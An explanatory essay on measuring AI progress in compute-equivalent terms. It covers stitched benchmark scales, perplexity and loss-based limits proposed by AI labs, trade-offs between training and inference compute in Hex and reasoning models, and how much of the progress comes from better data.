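Benchmarks with no models in common fall into separate groups, each with its own zero and unit, so the data can't determine the distance between a model in one group and a model in another. This is the case for recurrent translation systems with only a BLEU score and reasoning models with only a FrontierMath score. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses data from 2023 onwards, so its scale covers the arrival of reasoning models but not the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

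A longer chain of intermediate models and tests could connect these systems, but errors would accumulate. With k at 0.168, an error of 0.1 in capability changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.8. Five independent errors of that size would typically change it by a factor of nearly 4.

Using a single capability number also assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. The equation still predicts most of the variation in scores on well-covered benchmarks, so one number is a reasonable summary of recent language models.

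A single score combined across benchmarks would poorly summarize paradigms with very different strengths, because the result would depend mostly on which benchmarks the analyst included. Even splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight.

If developers train a linking model towards a test, they also distort the capability estimates for models that weren't trained that way. In the invented example, suppose special training raised the linking model's score on Test 2 from 12% to 27%. Test 2 would look one unit easier, and the new model's estimated capability would drop from 5 to 4. Special training for Test 1 would instead make the new model look stronger.

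The researchers looked for this problem by estimating capabilities separately from two sets of recent benchmarks, those with a score reported by a major developer and those without one. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that leaked questions had inflated scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Neither result rules out problems with the older benchmarks that link one generation of models to the next.

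Another approach is to get more information from saturated tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used an AI judge to compare pairs of correct solutions and identify which came from the more capable model. These comparisons predicted how 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 would perform on harder questions. The squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average older one. But a judge calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method failed at a change of paradigm, where a common scale would be most useful.

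### Prices at constant quality

Economists face a similar problem when they measure the price of a product that keeps improving. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that follows each model's listed price per token fell 7% a year, but most of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Zhu placed models on a single scale stitched together from 4,605 benchmark scores and estimated that the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

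Studies that track only the cheapest model above a fixed score find that prices fall much faster than in Zhu's index, which covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu cites one study in which prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

Zhu also examined the ten benchmarks that link models from before and after July 2024. Nine had enough data to check, and on six of these, models of equal estimated capability scored differently depending on their release date. The pattern is consistent with test questions leaking into training data.

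Removing the six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to reduce the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. Zhu's preferred method allows for errors in those estimates, and with it the reduction was smaller and uncertain, from 40% to 29%.

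The same problem can affect compute estimates, because the result of dividing a rise in b by k depends on distances along the scale, not just on ranks. A stitched scale can therefore rank every model correctly and still give the wrong compute-equivalent gain.

Prices are a poor substitute for compute when comparing paradigms. They cover running a model but not training it, and they include profit margins and the cost of chips. The price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task has fallen at constant quality.

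### Task length in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50%. This unit has a meaning outside AI, and it removes the need for linking models because the difficulty of a task comes from timing people. Each system only needs to attempt some tasks near its own limit.

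The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predict METR's horizons fairly well. The researchers fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

With the horizon measured in minutes, the formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for a formula based on a single science test, GPQA Diamond. A year of progress at the frontier (0.55 units) multiplies the horizon by 7.6.

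The main weakness is that a time horizon applies only to a particular kind of task, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. A pocket calculator can do a week's worth of human arithmetic in seconds, but it can't do a programming task that takes a person five minutes. Two paradigms can therefore be compared only on tasks that both can attempt. A system also has no measurable horizon if it fails every task that takes a person more than a few seconds, and measuring a system that completes the longest tasks requires longer ones, which are expensive to time.

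### Perplexity

*Perplexity* is another way of stating a language model's loss. If the model assigns probability q to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −ln q, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Systems don't bunch together at a perfect score, although their losses do get closer as they approach the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Any language model can also be scored on the same text, which made it possible to compare LSTMs with Transformers.

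The average loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts the text into tokens. Suppose a model's loss over a passage totals 300. If the tokeniser cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the average loss is 1.0, but with 250 longer tokens it is 1.2, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this effect.

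The choice of text is harder to correct for. A model trained on text similar to the test text will predict it better, even if it is no more capable in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on collections of text from different years, so they compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, and accepted noisier results.

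A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy also rises enough. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine yes-or-no questions and 0.001 on a tenth, while another gives it 0.7 on eight questions and 0.3 on two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the first has the higher average loss (0.70 compared with 0.53), and therefore the higher perplexity, because of its one confident mistake.

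### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that current methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. Developers could therefore use perplexity to set shared limits, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

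OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that was held out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

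Part of this pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If they don't, they would understate progress after GPT-4, because the new tokeniser's longer tokens are harder to predict. The sample of code is also small.

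Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three objections to using loss as a limit:

- it misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs
- developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test
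- a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous

Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan suggested combining several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The first objection matters most for measuring compute requirements. Kaplan supported it with figures for OpenAI's models, and a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them. The table adds capability estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The estimates for o1 and o3 are for the "high" setting, where the model reasons for longer.

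| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index | Capability in *A Rosetta Stone* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but is well behind o1 and o3 on both capability scales. Anthropic has an interest in the argument and produced the index in the third column, but the estimates in the last column come from other researchers and rank the models in the same order. Those estimates may favour reasoning models somewhat, because the underlying benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

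Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern among open-weight models. Models that had only been pretrained scored close to the best later versions on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far behind them on difficult mathematics and following instructions. Perplexity is therefore probably a better guide to knowledge than to reasoning.

Perplexity and capability scales also show acceleration in different years. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but the index did not show a corresponding change. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår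 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The 2024 acceleration in the capability index may come from one company. A pseudonymous writer argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in December 2026 that it was specific to OpenAI's models, which then took the lead. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If this is right, both accelerations could reflect large-scale training in reasoning, which the two companies adopted at different times.

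The choice between these scales can decide the result of a comparison between paradigms. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so the loss figures show no compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o1 scores 0.51 units higher than GPT-4o. With k at 0.168, this is a gain of about 21-fold, and with the k of a single Llama family, it is between 13-fold and 70-fold. That gain counts only training compute, although o1 also uses much more compute than GPT-4o to answer each question.

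## Counting training compute and search compute together

Compute-equivalent gains such as o1's leave out the compute used to run a model. All the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed took less than a tenth of the original training compute, but some multiplied the compute per answer by up to about 100.

This omission matters most when one paradigm learns in advance and another searches during use. A game program that searches with hand-written rules needs no training compute, so a ranking by training compute would put it ahead of every neural network. A ranking by compute per move could put it last. The chess computer Deep Blue was close to this kind of program, while AlphaZero combined training with search. To combine the two kinds of compute, we need to know how often people will use the system.

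### Total compute and the break-even point

If a system takes T FLOPs to train and u FLOPs per use, then over n uses

total compute = T + n·u

Suppose that method 1 needs less training than method 2 but more compute per use, and that both reach the same performance threshold. Setting the two totals equal gives

break-even number of uses = (T₂ − T₁) / (u₁ − u₂)

In a hypothetical case, a search method needs no training and uses 10¹⁵ FLOPs per decision, while a learning method needs 10²² FLOPs of training and 10¹² per decision. The two methods use the same total compute after 10²² / (10¹⁵ − 10¹²) decisions, which is almost exactly ten million. In a game where each side makes 40 moves, one player would make that many decisions in 250,000 games.

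The learning method has used ten times as much compute as the searching method after a million decisions, but about 90 times less after a billion. Its advantage can approach but never exceed 1,000-fold, because the searching method uses 1,000 times as much compute per decision. The number of decisions at which their totals are equal depends almost entirely on the learning method's training compute and the searching method's compute per decision. If the learning method needed ten times as much compute per decision, that number would change by only 1%.

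Search can also happen during training. AlphaZero, for example, searches during the self-play games it trains on, and that compute belongs in T.

Pretraining and per-task compute can be similar in size. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) examines two systems for solving visual puzzles that retrain briefly on each new puzzle. Pretraining one of them, VARC, took an average of 193 GPU-hours. In one configuration, retraining took 112 seconds per puzzle, so it would match the GPU time of pretraining after about 6,200 puzzles. Retraining took 76% of the GPU time over the whole study, but only because the researchers ran the 400-puzzle test 40 times.

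### The Hex experiments

The break-even formula compares two fixed systems. Developers can also shift compute between training and search within a single method, and Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and its difficulty changes with board size.

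Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. The results gave each snapshot an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A program that plays perfectly on these boards fixed the top of the scale.

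Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

All these tests used a search of 64 nodes, or positions examined, per move. Jones then took snapshots from the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 node to 512. Ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more search compute, down to a single node, where the network plays without looking ahead. Ten times more search therefore replaced about 7 times more training, and at that rate, going from 1 to 512 nodes is equivalent to about 200 times more training.

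Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one replaced the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

But the measured rate relates proportional changes in training and search compute, and search can still use far less compute in absolute terms. A network that plays 9×9 Hex perfectly needs about 500,000 FLOPs to evaluate a position, so a 64-node search takes about 32 million. Raising training compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs would save about 30 million FLOPs per move, so the savings would offset the extra training compute only after about 300 million moves.

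### Other ways to exchange the two

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists trade-offs between training and inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson collected in 2023. Each row of the table gives the largest increase in one kind of compute and the largest decrease in the other that leave performance unchanged. The original figures are in powers of ten.

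| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in compute per use |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning, which removes parts of a network | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, with answers that are cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated sampling, with answers that are expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |

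As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to cut one kind of compute by about a factor of 10 while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

Because training compute can be exchanged for compute in use, a method doesn't have one fixed T and u. Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute and use takes 100, and multiplying training compute by any factor divides the compute for use by the same factor. Ten times more training then cuts the compute for use to 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20. In general, if training has to rise by β powers of ten to cut use by α powers of ten, the total is lowest when training makes up α / (α + β) of it. At the Hex rate, this share is 54%.

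With a one-for-one exchange between training and search compute, the lowest total compute grows with the square root of the number of uses. A hundred times as many uses would take ten times as much compute, because the developer would train the system for longer to reduce the compute needed for each use. A fair comparison of paradigms should therefore use each method's best split between training and search for the expected number of uses.

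In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models that answer a question several times. Drawing k answers from a model with N parameters takes about 2Nk FLOPs per token, so the compute for one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 70 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. Using 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, they found that when the compute available for answering is fixed, it is best to use a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models this way, and the results confirmed the prediction.

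In these results, a question counts as solved if any of the k answers is right, which is useful only when someone can recognise the right one. Roberts and colleagues also set separate limits for training compute and compute per use, so their calculation does not show how the best model changes with the number of uses.

For recent large models, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the exchange from published results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To reach 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs used 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is very close to the rate in Hex, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 powers of ten, which would be 25-fold.

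The match may be a coincidence, because tokens don't measure compute directly. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, each token from the smaller models takes about 3.2 times less compute, and the exchange rate in FLOPs is only about 4.6-fold. The models in the two groups also come from different developers and dates, so some of the difference may come from better methods.

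### Reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model. They calculated these compute-equivalent gains from an S-shaped curve fitted to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9-fold. Across three science and mathematics tests, and with a pair of Claude models added, the gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of 10-fold. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

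The compute used per answer rose much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Turning it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

A rough calculation shows when the tenfold gain in training compute outweighs the extra compute per answer. Let T be the base model's training compute and u its compute per answer. With answers 30 times as long, the reasoning model uses 1.2T for training and 30u per answer. A conventional model trained with 10T uses 3.2u per answer, if model size grows with the square root of training compute. The reasoning model uses less compute in total until the number of answers reaches 8.8T / (26.8u), or about a third of T/u.

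For a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens that gives 1,000-token answers, T/u is 3 × 10¹⁰, so the break-even point is about 10 billion answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said the company generated 100 billion tokens a day, a figure Epoch AI cites. At that rate, a service giving 1,000-token answers would break even in 100 days. For a popular model, reasoning could therefore use more total compute than ten times more pretraining. But users don't need long reasoning for every question, and, as Ho and Berg point out, there may not be enough text for many times larger pretraining runs.

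Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a larger share for longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used. The distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score up to this line is the gain at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the gain comes from using more tokens.

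| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's method is better because it corrects for the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes even without extended thinking. But it covers a single pair of models, and both analyses assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7. The split between training and longer reasoning is also partly a matter of definition. Ord notes that the training allowed the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, so the gain from longer reasoning depends on training too.

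### Reversing the result by changing what counts

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reasoning and model size in a controlled experiment. One large model answered the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off. The researchers trained small models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the two sets of answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks.

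Models trained on reasoning scored higher than conventional models of equal size in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4%, ahead of a conventional one with 14 billion at 53.6%. At equal training compute, however, the conventional models generally did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models also gave answers 7 to 15 times as long, and were competitive in compute per use only on open-ended tasks, mainly with at least 7 billion parameters.

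The training figures seem to cover only this last stage of training. Pretraining usually takes far more compute, and it takes more for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a smaller one from the same family trained on similar data. If pretraining were counted, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model would probably need less training compute, not more. Such a comparison can also include or leave out the compute spent on the teacher model.

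The same shift between stages affects comparisons over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Readers discussing *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered whether reasoning makes such comparisons improper, because newer models may, like Qwen3-30B-A3B, offset part of the savings in training compute by using more compute per answer.

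### Reinforcement learning as a third quantity

Reasoning models also make T harder to define, because it now includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics test, using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is about half the first, matching the gain from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

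This tradeoff was favorable while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord also estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more search, a rate for which Ord cites Jones. But Jones's own figure gives 15², or 225 times more search. At that rate, reinforcement learning would still have to increase about 50,000-fold, rather than a million-fold.

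Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is a few points from graphs with no numbers on the compute axis. One version of OpenAI's graph does show relative amounts of compute, so that part of the objection is weak. Epoch AI's stronger point is that a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope in a separate study, so the 10,000-fold figure may describe OpenAI's early methods and not reinforcement learning in general.

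### Levels that search cannot reach

Repeated sampling shows most simply why more search sometimes fails. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If p is one in a billion, it takes about 690 million attempts, and if p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

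Models with the same average score can gain different amounts from repeated attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of two problems will almost certainly solve both within ten attempts at each. A model that always solves one and never solves the other also averages 50%, but more attempts will not raise its score.

Other forms of search level off too. In Hex, each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that longer reasoning stopped improving a language model's accuracy beyond a certain length. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus among models from every half-year examined, although newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before reaching one. These plateaus limit how far the exchange rate can be extended. At the Hex rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would need about 3,400 times more search to match one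 trained with 10²⁷, but its scores might well level off before then.

The benefit of search compute also depends on the task. On *GIM* (2026), a broad test of AI models, raising the reasoning setting from medium to high improved logical reasoning about twice as much as world knowledge. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to the highest setting brought almost no gain. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked. Looking things up can help where reasoning doesn't. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found that, on a broad knowledge test, letting a model retrieve documents and compare several of its own answers helped at least as much as 11 times more pretraining.

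The gain from each additional token also depends on model size. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models released on the same day, one with 9 times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

Epoch AI adds that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of compute per use. Nobody can test every amount, so this means that the older models failed at every budget tried. For such tasks, the older models' compute per use is "not reached", as it is for an old training method that never reached the threshold.

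### Why falling prices don't measure training requirements

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of using models falls at a fixed score. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted an equation with the score and the date as inputs, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

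The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the uncertainty interval was wide enough to include no decline. As in the comparisons of training compute, the rate depended on the score level. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

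To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which sell at smaller profit margins because anyone can run them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs left a yearly improvement of about 3-fold. This result depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models, the GPQA figure was 0.85-fold, which would mean a slight decline in efficiency.

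Even the 3-fold figure is not a rate for training requirements, because developers can train a model more to reduce the compute each use needs. In the first row of the table of exchanges, 16 times more training compute cuts the compute per use fivefold at the same performance. Without any new invention, a price index would show a fivefold improvement, while a training-only measure would show a 16-fold increase in requirements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar rate, with 10 to 100 times more training compute for each tenfold reduction in compute per use.

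Prices per token are even less informative. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, and that December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost 9-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about 3-fold, because each token had become more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of using the best available model has meanwhile risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times more compute, the new record costs 10 times as much as the last one. When the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software.

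A reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong also finds that more compute per use has little effect on progress in software tasks. Even when its author capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what a human would cost, the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every three months. Progress therefore depends more on increased compute per use for some tasks than for others, so a rate from one benchmark is a poor correction for another.

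### What to report

In the invented case from the start of this section, the ranking depends on which figure is reported. All amounts in the table are in FLOPs.

| Figure reported | Searching method | Learning method | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 0 | 10²² | Who has enough compute to build the system? |
| Per decision | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | How many decisions can a given computer make? |
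| Total for a million decisions | 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²² | Which method takes less compute for a small project? |
| Total for a billion decisions | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²² | Which method takes less compute for a widely used service? |

Training compute is the right figure for a law that limits the size of training runs, although regulators also need to know how far a developer could use search to make up for a smaller run. Compute per use is better for estimating how many copies of a system could run at once. The lifetime total suits questions about how much compute a whole project takes, but it requires a forecast of use. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives an example in which a developer with 10²⁶ FLOPs each for training and use could double the output by doubling either one, so neither figure is enough alone.

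Researchers can avoid choosing a number of uses by plotting a curve of the least compute per use that reaches the threshold for each amount of training compute. If one method's curve lies below the other's everywhere, that method needs less total compute for any number of uses. If the curves cross, which method needs less can depend on the number of uses. Jones's experiments produced such curves for Hex, but doing the same for large language models would require many training runs and tests at many search budgets.

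Researchers can give each model enough compute for its score to level off, instead of holding the score fixed. METR (2026) notes that this method fails if the score never levels off.

When measuring a full curve would take too many resources, researchers should report T and u separately, along with the threshold and the number of attempts allowed. Readers can then calculate the total for any number of uses. Gundlach and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to publish the resources used to obtain each score, because outsiders can't estimate u without token counts.

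## Counting data and the compute that produced it

A count of training compute includes the operations used to train a model, but not the work that went into its data. If a new method also comes with better data, the method's benefit will be overstated in a simple comparison of compute. Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score with raw web text, and a new method needs 10 with filtered text. If the old method would need only 20 units with the filtered text, the text accounts for a factor of 5 in the tenfold reduction and the new method for a factor of 2.

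Sometimes the better data come from another model, which took compute to train and run. When that compute is included, a method that seemed to save compute can turn out to use more.

### The argument that most progress is in data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that if compute requirements fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are not very different. Better data could explain much of the gap, and Epoch AI credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view.

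Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. The main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more data, and that data was much closer to what benchmarks test, with large amounts of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay experts to write such material. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover.

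If that is right, a compute-equivalent gain from better data may apply only to the tasks the data were chosen for. However, Millidge gave no measurements. A larger dataset also usually means more training compute, so part of Qwen3's lead is probably ordinary scaling. To settle this, Millidge suggested training models with the 2022 and 2025 recipes on the datasets of both years, using the same compute.

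### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han ran a larger version of this test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe (the model's architecture, training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. UltraFineWeb is far larger and more elaborately filtered.

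The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget, they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and looked for the least compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the older one's score.

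At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data brought a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han also give a yearly rate for changing both at once, which implies a total gain of about 15-fold.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.24-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Data | 1.51-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Both | 1.57-fold | about 15-fold |

The separate gains multiply to 44, about three times the joint gain. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in score points don't necessarily multiply in compute, because gaining one more point can require a different factor of compute at different places on the curve.

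The share due to data therefore depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, changing the data first gives a factor of 12 for data and leaves about 1.25 for the recipe, so data account for 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7 for the recipe and leaves about 4 for data, which lowers the data share to 52%. Better data matter at least as much as better recipes in both cases, but "three times as much" is only one possible summary of their relative importance.

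Patel and Han could not compare the datasets by loss, because a model tends to have lower loss on test text that resembles its training data. They used loss only within one dataset, to pick the model sizes.

Benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of this specialised material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Different datasets would probably do better on a programming benchmark. Benchmark scores are also noisy. The NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, although it had a lower loss on the same educational web text.

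Tuning adds uncertainty, mainly to the recipe gains. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to set the rates for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used its developers' own settings, which already covered models this small. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars.

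The most important limitation is scale. The largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Patel and Han argue that better recipes may have helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they kept training stable and fitted models into memory. Small runs don't show these benefits. All the models also shared one tokeniser and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the experiments couldn't measure improvements in tokenisers or the handling of long texts. Patel and Han cite these limits as reasons why their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the roughly 3-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

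### Whether better data help as much at larger scales

Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text without losing much. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

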